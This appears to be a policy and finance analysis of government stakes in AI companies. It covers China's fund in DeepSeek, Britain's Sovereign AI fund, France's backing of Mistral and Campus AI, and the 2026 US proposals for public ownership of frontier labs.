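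Both governments have also made it harder for American investors to take part. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars them from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires them to report investments in developers of some smaller models. Lazarus describes the rule as a ban on backing Chinese AI and chip companies, which is broader than the actual rule. In late April 2026 China's planning agency told the AI developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept US capital without its permission. Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus had reportedly alarmed Beijing.

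These restrictions came too late to explain most of the growth in state deals, but they may better explain why private money has not returned. Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 but only $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, so state investors have become more prominent in a smaller market. DeepSeek does not fit this account well, because it had no foreign investors to replace and raised about $23 billion in its two rounds, four-fifths of it from Liang, private companies and private funds.

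### State control, state support or founder control

TNW expected a state-led round to bring demands about content controls, data storage and which customers to favour. A 0.4% stake is far too small to enforce such demands, and Liang's control of the votes protects him from his investors. But it does little to protect him from the Chinese government, which can make the same demands without owning shares because it regulates AI models and can decide whose money a lab accepts.

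In Zhang's account, the state acts like a large technology platform, investing in companies at every level of the industry so that their products work together. She thinks it naive to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and every developer who builds on such a model is a potential customer for Chinese hardware. The October list of investors fits her account well, because it included the memory maker CXMT and the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC.

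DeepSeek released V4 in April, before the AI fund had invested, so the fund's vote cannot have caused the work with Huawei. The Information also reported that DeepSeek doubled its October target partly because Nvidia's best chips had become more expensive, which suggests that DeepSeek still wants to buy them.

The evidence best supports the view that Liang designed the structure to keep investors from interfering. He told them in May that DeepSeek was interested only in whatever would make its models more intelligent, a source told Jiang. Liang's team checked the identities of the limited partners behind each fund. Some investors asked for better terms in October, and 杨 reports that nearly all of them learned there was no room to negotiate.

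Liang does not need the no-vote rule yet, because investors in the two rounds together hold about 25% of DeepSeek, which would not be enough to block anything even if they could vote. Another round the size of October's would raise investors' combined share to about 38%, enough to block major changes if they had kept their votes.

Liang's reason for making an exception for the AI fund is less clear. DeepSeek hardly needed the fund's 1 billion yuan when he was putting in twenty times as much. He may have wanted the government's goodwill, or thought it unwise to turn a national fund away. Either would explain why the fund got better terms than Tencent while investing a tenth as much.

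### Whether DeepSeek's models stay open

TNW also wondered whether DeepSeek would keep publishing its model weights once it had a state shareholder. There is no sign so far that it has stopped. In July 虎嗅网 described it as the only leading Chinese developer still committed to a purely open approach, though it keeps some of its optimisation methods private. In October Global Times cited analysts who still counted open-source development among DeepSeek's strengths.

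The state has its own reason to want open models. If Zhang is right, models that run well on Huawei's chips help Chinese hardware more when developers everywhere can download them. People close to Liang also say he firmly supports open release.

The pressure to close the models may come from the planned listing instead. A company that runs DeepSeek's models on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing, and 虎嗅网 warns that free models draw away paying users. Investors who bought at a valuation of $92 billion will want revenue that justifies it. DeepSeek released the V4 preview before it had any of their money, so a better test will be whether it publishes the weights of the first large model it trains with the new funds.

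## Britain's Sovereign AI fund and France's backing of Mistral

Britain and France, like China, have put public money into AI companies at home. While Gulf governments could hope to receive computing power or the use of models along with their shares, the British and French governments mostly give such benefits to the companies they invest in.

### What the British fund offers

Britain launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 with £500 million ($675 million). It is an industrial-policy fund rather than a sovereign wealth fund. In *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the UK government compares it to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it".

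Britain's Sovereign AI fund buys shares in young companies as a venture fund would, typically for £1 million to £10 million. It also supports them like an accelerator, and a company can get up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At launch, the government also promised companies the fund invests in visa decisions within a working day and ten free visas for researchers they hire from abroad.

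The fund has since expanded its offer. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme to buy up to £100 million of new AI systems from startups, for uses such as hospital administration and defence. The startups keep their intellectual property. Companies can also reclaim visa fees and health surcharges when they recruit foreigners into research jobs in Britain. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* adds that the fund will pay the legal fees of a foreign startup that wants to become a UK company.

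Only part of the £500 million is for buying shares. The launch announcement mentions £282 million for research and development, including grants for datasets. If that comes out of the £500 million, at most £218 million was left for shares, enough for about 22 stakes of £10 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million in October, mainly for direct investment. The fund's website now puts its size at more than £600 million, so the government must have added money elsewhere or changed what it counts.

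British Technology Investments Ltd and an independent investment committee choose the companies, not ministers, according to a written answer from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). In the UK government's *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, the minister then responsible promised that the committee would decide "free from political interference".

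### Shares with compute, or compute alone

| | Companies that sell shares | Companies that get compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Typically £1 million to £10 million | None |
| Compute | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Up to 1 million GPU hours |
| Help with visas | Yes | Reimbursement, if the company qualifies |
| What the fund receives | Shares | From some companies, a right of first refusal on future investment |

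The fund first bought shares in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of AI chips work together. Six other companies received only compute. They include Prima Mente, which builds AI models to study brain diseases, and Cosine, which makes coding agents for defence and regulated industries. The fund obtained a right of first refusal from "a number of" the six, but the government has not said which ones or what triggers the right.

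Suppose a startup gets compute worth £2 million from the fund and later raises £20 million at a post-money valuation of £100 million. If the fund's right covers £5 million of that round, it can buy 5% of the company. It pays the same price as other investors, with no discount for the compute it provided. The right is useful if the round is so popular that the fund would otherwise get no shares.

The fund could instead have asked for £2 million of shares in return for the compute. If the startup was worth £20 million, that would have been 10% of the company. New shares in the later round would have cut the stake to 8%, worth £8 million. Founders would find this deal much less attractive, and those with the best prospects might refuse it. Founders give up less under the right of first refusal, but it could put off private investors, who could spend weeks researching a startup and then lose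 part of the deal to the government.

### What a million GPU hours are worth

The hours are on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Cloud companies have commonly charged about $2 to $4 an hour for comparable chips, depending on contract length and chip scarcity. At those prices, a full grant is worth $2 million to $4 million, or roughly £1.5 million to £3 million. That is more than the fund's smallest investment but less than a third of its largest, which is £10 million.

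A startup could use its million hours by running 1,000 chips for six weeks. If the chips worked at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, around a seventieth of the 10^26 limit in the US Diffusion Rule. That could be plenty for a specialised model of proteins or cells, but far too little for a general model at the frontier.

Demand for the fund's compute is much greater than supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which could provide about 48 million hours a year running continuously. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to startups. University researchers use the same machine, so the grants delay some of their research.

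### Ineffable Intelligence

The fund's second equity investment was in Ineffable Intelligence, a British neolab founded by David Silver, who previously led Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ineffable wants to build AI that discovers new knowledge this way instead of imitating human writing. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. That round was about 60% larger than the entire British fund at launch.

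The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* announced that the fund and the British Business Bank, a state development bank, would both invest, but did not give either amount. If the fund invested £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied 1.2% of the round and bought about 0.26% of the company. These figures exclude the bank's investment.

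Such a stake carries very little formal power. Blocking a change to a British company's constitution takes more than 25% of the votes, about a hundred times what £10 million would have bought. China's state AI fund got an almost identical 0.28% of DeepSeek in June, but DeepSeek gave it a vote that it refused to Tencent. There is no sign that Ineffable gave the British fund better terms than it gave its private investors.

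The fund may still gain by hearing about Ineffable's plans early and being welcome in later funding rounds, and ministers can point to a famous researcher who chose to stay in Britain. Sovereign AI (2026) also offered Ineffable visas and time on public supercomputers. These might give a small startup a strong reason to stay, but they matter less to a company that has raised $1.1 billion. At $3 an hour, Ineffable could buy a million GPU hours for under 0.3% of that money.

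### Isomorphic Labs, Fractile and later deals

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it does | Other British state investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Callosum | Software for mixing AI chips | None announced |
| April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns by trial and error | British Business Bank |
| May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery | None announced |
| August | Probably Olix | AI chips | None announced |
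| 5 November | Potential Sciences | AI for designing medicines | None announced |
| 11 November | Fractile | AI chips | British Business Bank |
| 23 November | Agon | Autonomous defence systems | National Security Strategic Investment Fund |

The fund has also invested in CuspAI, an AI startup. The Cabinet Office's August announcement, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), probably concerns Olix, which raised money that month. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) reports that Potential Sciences received money and compute. Its *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) reports that Agon's other state investor specialises in security technology.

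Isomorphic Labs is an odd choice for a fund that wants to keep British startups independent of foreign technology companies, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists it among the fund's early-stage investments but does not give the size of the stake. MGX is also a shareholder. Isomorphic could probably have raised the money without the British government, so the case for investing depends on the financial return or on keeping its laboratories in the country.

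The unknown investment amount matters most for Fractile, a chip designer. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) describes a round of more than £500 million that valued the company at over £5 billion. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, citing the Telegraph shortly before the deal, put the fund's own investment at "hundreds of millions of pounds". Even £200 million would be twenty times the fund's usual maximum of £10 million and nearly a third of its money. It would buy about 4% of Fractile, compared with 0.2% for £10 million. The government has not confirmed the figure, and the Telegraph may have confused the fund's contribution with the size of the round.

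### Whether anything ties the companies to Britain

Britain has often lost control of its most promising AI companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and many startups that stay independent raise their later rounds from American investors. The government wants companies to "start, scale and stay" in Britain, and some national funds write this into their contracts. When Sovereign AI launched, Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* noted that such funds often ask a company to keep its research in the country, and that it was unclear whether Sovereign AI would.

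Britain's Sovereign AI fund apparently does not require the companies it backs to stay in Britain. Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, published the government's replies to freedom of information requests. In *Who owns the future?*, he concludes from them that the government attached no conditions to its investments and that Americans own more than a third of the companies it has backed. Darling is campaigning for stricter conditions, but the fund's own pitch to founders also suggests that it adds none. It tells them that any serious venture firm can write a cheque and that "We match their terms". A private investor has no reason to ask a company to stay in Britain, and a good reason not to, because the highest bidder for it may well be American.

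The share of American-owned companies depends on what counts as ownership. A startup with British founders and staff may have an American parent company because American investors prefer one. Odyssey, one of the six that received only compute, has British founders and works in both Britain and California. A company that starts out British-owned can also become largely American-owned as it raises more money. Fractile's November investors included CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, all American.

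Darling overstates the problem in calling the state "helpless" to stop a large technology company from buying one of these startups. The National Security and Investment Act already gives the government a say in many such purchases, whether or not it owns shares. But the government can block a sale only on national security grounds, and the Act would not normally stop a company from moving its own researchers to California.

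The fund's other benefits tie companies to Britain less strongly. Applicants for compute must show that they do substantial AI research in Britain, and the visa money is only for jobs there. A company that moved away would lose future help but could keep what it had already received. The fund could require companies to repay the value of their compute if they moved their research abroad within five years. A repayment of £2 million would not stop a company worth billions from leaving, but it might influence a younger one, and the public would get its money back.

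### Too little money, and who gains from it

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund is about 1% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. It is also small compared with other European programmes. Bristows cites a Sifted count of nearly €80 billion in public commitments to European venture funds and startups since early 2025, though €70 billion of that is a European Investment Bank programme for technology in general.

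Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* says the fund will concentrate on areas where Britain can win instead of trying to outspend larger economies. Narayan told Parliament in June that the fund does not seek total self-sufficiency. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a note for American exporters, quotes the British aim as "about leverage, not control". That is a sensible aim for £500 million, but the leverage would have to come from British companies making something other countries need, such as Fractile's chips. A 0.2% shareholding does not let the government decide who can buy those chips.

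In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd, a minister, argued that the fund is only one part of the policy, along with public compute, government purchasing and special zones for data centres (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Baroness Berger pointed to France, Germany, South Korea and other countries that are investing in their own AI models.

The second criticism is that the public takes risks while private investors make most of the profit. This criticism is weak when applied to the shares, because the fund invests on commercial terms beside private investors, and its money doubles if a company's value doubles. It is stronger for the free compute, because every shareholder benefits from it. If a grant worth £2 million raises a startup's value by £2 million, a fund with 5% of the shares recovers £100,000. With 0.26% of Ineffable, it would recover about £5,000.

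The government can reply that it does not judge the fund by profit alone. In the May answer, Narayan said it will also consider how well the fund keeps important AI companies in Britain and how much private capital it attracts. These are reasonable goals, but success will be hard to measure. Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable, for example, and it is hard to believe that many did so because of a British cheque for about £10 million.

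In October 2026 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, urged UK Research and Innovation, which funds much of the country's science, to take more equity in the companies it supports. *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that taxpayers should get "a fair return" when a company they helped to start succeeds. The committee was not examining Sovereign AI, but its argument supports the fund's purchases of shares and counts against giving companies compute in exchange for only a right to invest later.

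The government's secrecy about how much it invests is harder to defend because, unlike most venture funds, it is investing taxpayers' money. The government says the amounts are commercially sensitive and that venture funds do not publish theirs either. The amounts may come out anyway, because British companies have to publicly file the number and price of new shares and, usually once a year, a list of shareholders. These filings are often enough to work out roughly what an investor paid. For Fractile, they could show whether the government put in £10 million or £200 million.

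Undisclosed amounts also make conflicts of interest harder to judge. *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain's Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit* (Williamson, 2026) reports on a private disclosure by the fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, which the government sent to a news site by mistake. Ashman used to work for an investment group that backed CuspAI and Olix, and is still entitled to part of its profits on both. Williamson reports that she also has a personal investment in a third company the fund supports. Experienced venture investors usually have interests like these, which are not evidence of favouritism. Ashman declared them to the government in a statement dated 10 November, and may also have declared them earlier. The public could judge the arrangement better if the fund published these interests and a record of who took part in each decision.

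Some members of the House of Lords want the fund to set a copyright condition for the companies it supports. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* records a complaint that the fund requires companies to obey UK law but will not say whether it would support a company that trains its models abroad on British work without a licence.

### Bpifrance, Mistral and Campus AI

France has its own general AI lab, Mistral, which three French researchers founded in 2023. The state bank Bpifrance was among its first investors and has joined later rounds. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion of that in return for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on an advisory committee.

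Bpifrance was one of seven existing investors that Mistral named in the round. If the seven split the other €400 million equally, each paid about €57 million for roughly 0.5% of the company. Bpifrance also holds shares from earlier rounds, but neither it nor Mistral has published its total stake. There is no public evidence that Bpifrance has a veto or a board seat, and ASML, which invested much more, received only an advisory role.

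The French state's more important contribution may be Campus AI, a data-centre project near Paris that Bpifrance, MGX, Mistral and Nvidia announced in May 2025. They first planned 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and later raised that to as much as 3. At 3 gigawatts, the campus would use about 600 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which uses about 5 megawatts. It would also cost about $150 billion including chips, far more than Mistral could pay for alone, based on the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's US Stargate project.

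Mistral gets priority access to the campus's computing capacity, while the venture's two state-backed investors do not. Priority is valuable when chips are scarce, and it may also keep MGX from steering capacity to rival labs that it owns shares in and that could pay more. The partners have not published how much capacity the priority covers, how long it lasts or whether Mistral gets a lower price. If Mistral has to pay the market rate, priority only saves it from waiting for capacity.

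Bpifrance has invested in both Mistral and the data centre campus, so a high rent would help one investment at the expense of the other. MGX has no reported stake in Mistral and would presumably prefer to charge more. Mistral's contract with the campus therefore matters more to the company than Bpifrance's small shareholding does.

The campus would tie AI work to France in a way that the British fund's shares do not tie it to Britain, because a multi-gigawatt data centre cannot be moved abroad as a lab's headquarters can. French courts and regulators would keep authority over the campus even though an Emirati fund owns part of it. Mistral could still rent computing power in other countries. The campus is also still only planned, and the partners did not expect it to open before 2028.

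## The proposal that the US government own part of the AI labs

In 2026 several American politicians and executives proposed that the US government get shares in AI labs for free, as a gift or as a tax. Britain and France had paid for their shares in AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman, President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders all support some version of the idea, but they disagree about how much the public should own and whether it should have any control over the labs.

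### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Size | How the government gets the shares | Votes | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Open | Open | Not mentioned | Payments to citizens |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of each leading lab | Gift | Undecided | Yearly payments, as in Alaska |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Tax paid in new shares | Half of every class, and board seats | Payments to citizens and public services |
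| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's preference | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Children's investment accounts |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's preference | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | A type of sovereign wealth fund |

OpenAI and Sanders published the proposals in the first and third rows. The other three rows rest on unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would buy long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers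 and AI companies would work out where the fund's first money would come from. Such a fund might own very little of OpenAI.

Altman had elsewhere made a more definite suggestion, that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own more than 5% of each company by the third year and about 22% after ten years.

The 5% offer is therefore modest by Altman's own standard. The Financial Times reported it on 2 July, citing two people familiar with the talks, who called the talks early and conceptual. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading US lab to give the same percentage to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth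 about $42.6 billion.

A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would distribute about $2.1 billion annually from that stake, or $6 per American. A matching gift from Anthropic, at its May valuation, would have added about $7 per person. By comparison, Alaska paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate the shares, but that nobody has settled what voting rights they would carry. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, the foundation's stake would shrink to 24.7%, and OpenAI and the government would have to decide whether the foundation's control needed new terms.

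### What Sanders's bill would take

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A lab with a billion shares would issue another billion, and an investor who owned 10% would then own 5%.

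*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calls this a "one-time" tax, but the bill also taxes all shares issued later, including those for employees. This matters a lot to labs that keep raising money. If a lab sold 10% of itself to new investors, the government would stay at 50%, while the other existing owners would drop from 50% to 40%.

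The bill reaches far beyond the labs. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion at their spring valuations, so most of the estimated $7 trillion fund would have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and other technology firms. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business, which seems unrealistic for Google or Microsoft. Read literally, the bill also bars any entity with another line of business from owning an AI company, so Amazon and Google might have to give up their shares in Anthropic.

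The government would receive half of each class of shares, so the special share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority would not stop it from holding exactly half the votes. It could then block any shareholder decision, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

A new seven-member commission would cast these votes and appoint as many directors to each board as the shares allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this hurt the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. No foreign state investor is known to have comparable power in a frontier lab. China's AI fund reportedly has a vote in DeepSeek, but only about 0.4% of the shares.

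The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, with at most four from one party. The president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Trump administration has challenged similar limits on removal at other agencies in court, so the commission could be less independent than Sanders intends. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

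Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, which would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. The source of the cash is unclear. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares, but without dividends or share sales it would have no money to pay out. Selling 5% of its shares each year would raise cash but reduce the fund's control, as its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

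His office also states that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments would still shrink if share prices fell.

### Children's accounts or a sovereign fund

Semafor reported in June that Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects control as well as who gets the money. A sovereign fund could keep the shares and vote them, but by law Trump Accounts can hold only low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies. Unless Congress changed that rule, the government would have to sell the labs' shares and deposit the cash. Fund managers, rather than officials, would then vote any lab shares the accounts held indirectly.

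Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, but officials dropped the idea amid concerns about the national debt. A government that borrows to buy shares loses money if the shares return less than the interest on the debt. That objection is much weaker if the labs donate the shares or pay a tax in shares, although the government could still sell them to reduce its debt.

### What the government got at Intel

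The Trump administration already owns stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The most useful precedent is Intel. In August 2025 the government converted grants for chip factories into 9.9% of the company at $20.47 a share, an investment Intel put at $8.9 billion. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so it is hard to call the company's consent entirely free.

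Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and that it would vote with Intel's board on most matters. This arrangement strengthens the board against other shareholders and gives officials little power to direct the company. If the government held 5% of OpenAI on the same terms, it would normally vote with the board, which the foundation controls.

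Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by early July 2026, partly because chip stocks rose generally. The government's stake was then worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI. But Fortune (2026) notes that income from the government's shareholdings has no set use, so the Intel stake is no precedent for paying the gains to citizens.

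The Intel deal would also be hard to repeat with the AI labs. Congress had approved money for chip makers, which the government could exchange for Intel shares. The labs have no comparable grants, and buying 9.9% of OpenAI at its March valuation would have cost about $84 billion. Axios therefore expects a deal with them to require an act of Congress, even if the labs gave the shares away.

### A shareholder that can delay a model

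In June 2026 the government showed how much power it has over labs it doesn't own. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking them to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide until 1 July. In late June OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval.

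Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI, and officials have to decide whether a new OpenAI model is too dangerous to release.

1. A delay costs OpenAI sales, and investors cut its value by 2%, or about $17 billion.
2. The government's stake loses about $850 million. With Sanders's 50%, it would lose $8.5 billion.
3. If officials approve the model, the government avoids that loss immediately. Any harm from the model would come later and fall mostly on other people.

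The government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $850 million alone should not sway anyone. Political pressure probably matters more, because Trump has promised that "the public will become very rich", and an official who delayed a model would reduce the payments voters expected.

If the government owned part of only one lab, it could also gain by delaying that lab's rivals. In June it used legal controls against Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI, perhaps with a warning. It had no stake in either company, so profit cannot explain the difference. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect favouritism.

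Altman's plan for equal gifts from every lab would solve that problem if they all joined. It would also give the government a reason to be lenient with the whole industry and to keep out Chinese competitors. Prospect suggests that Altman may consider 5% well worth giving in return for protection from regulation. It compares the government's position to that of Norway, which owns a fund built on oil revenue and keeps licensing new drilling.

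Defenders can reply that the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits and still regulates them. This is a good answer to the claim that any financial interest corrupts a regulator. But a shareholding creates a more immediate incentive, because a share price can fall the day officials announce a delay, while an unprofitable company may owe no profit tax for years.

Sanders's commission would itself face the conflict, because its duty to protect public safety could require it to slow a company down, as Sanders wants, but a 10% fall in the fund's value would cut payments by about $100 a person. Moving the votes to an independent commission would not remove the president's interest, since his officials would still control export licences and voters would still expect their payments.

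The government's power to delay a model could also help it obtain shares. Semafor's reporter thought the controls on Anthropic might be a "stepping stone" towards public ownership. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences. The report of OpenAI's offer came six days after the company delayed GPT-5.6. Altman had first pitched a government stake in early 2025, so the delay did not give him the idea, but it may have made him keener to win the government's support. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to gain favour.

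### The public's claim and Sacks's objection

Senator Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that everyone should benefit from the wealth it produces. Altman reportedly argues that a financial interest is the best way to share the gains. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares, so most people would gain little from rising AI stocks. Trump has added a political reason, telling reporters that if Americans share in AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

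Unlike Alaska's and Norway's oil funds, which hold many kinds of investment, a fund full of AI shares would lose heavily if the industry did. That concentration could be useful, though, because AI shares should do best if AI replaces many workers, which is when people would most need the money. Still, even Sanders's $350 billion a year would cover only 3% of US workers' earnings, which Prospect puts at almost $12 trillion in 2024.

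Taxes could raise money without making the government an owner. Critics of the 5% offer have suggested taking a share of the labs' pre-tax income or taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that their models process. A tax on profits would raise little in the near term, since OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Shares let the public gain before a lab makes any profit, but they may end up worthless. Lichtenberg calls a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". The phrase is unfair to a plan in which the government pays nothing, but owning part of a lab might make it harder for the government to let it fail. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, though Congress could still rescue them with other money.

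David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the power that ownership would give the state. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports his warning that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. Sacks fears a government that owned and controlled AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He expects conservatives to be among the targets.

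Sacks's objection is strongest against Sanders's bill, which would put government-chosen directors on the boards of all the leading labs. It is weaker against a 5% non-voting stake, which would give officials far less power than they used against Anthropic in June. Sacks could fairly answer that a shared financial interest would bring a lab and the government closer even without votes. But the same concern would apply to the Pentagon's contracts with the labs, or any other large government purchase.

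Many Americans already have a small interest in the labs through public pension funds. These funds commonly hold shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, which own parts of Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so a pension fund with 0.1% of Amazon indirectly held more than $150 million of Anthropic at the November offering price. Some pension funds also invest in labs as limited partners in venture funds. These holdings give the pension funds no say in how a lab is run, and the gains go to their members or to the taxpayers who would otherwise cover a shortfall. People without a pension or savings get nothing, and OpenAI's public wealth fund is supposed to include them.

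### Who stayed out, and Anthropic's own fund

Most of the industry was unenthusiastic about the idea. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly, and by early July Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join Altman's plan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed it with the White House. Sanders's bill nevertheless lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund. This overstates their support, particularly Musk's. In the remark the bill quotes, he calls for federal cheques and does not mention a fund.

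Anthropic later made a pledge that does not involve the government. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, it committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the May valuation, those shares were worth about $48 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's reported offer. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. If the value tripled from that baseline, the board could add 8% if each step is measured from the baseline, or 4% if each is measured from the previous step.

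The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It could give to charities or directly to groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI, but it may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days later that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. It also reported Anthropic's estimate that this pledge and earlier ones together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit.

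The public would therefore depend on Anthropic's choices and would have no vote or legal claim. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund should not add to the founders' power. The arrangement also avoids a conflict of interest for the government, because officials who delayed a Claude model would not reduce the value of a public fund they ran.

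The same week, Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX, which owns xAI, "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December neither the White House nor any lab had announced a transfer of shares to the government, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again. Even if a new Congress passed it, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

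A voluntary gift may be easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which now has public shareholders who might object to giving away part of the company. OpenAI will face the same problem after its planned listing, so it has limited time to agree on a stake.

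## What finance research has measured about state shareholders

Economists have tested whether a government changes a company by owning part of it, as both supporters and critics of state money in AI labs tend to assume. They ran these tests on listed companies, whose share prices and accounts are public. Their results conflict, and no major study covers frontier labs.

### How an event study works

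Most of this research uses event studies, which measure the shares' abnormal return over the few days around the announcement of an investment. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return researchers would have expected given how the market moved.

Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. In the three days around the news that a state fund has bought a stake, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 3%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 1.8%. If the company was worth $10 billion, its value rose about $180 million more than expected from the market's rise.

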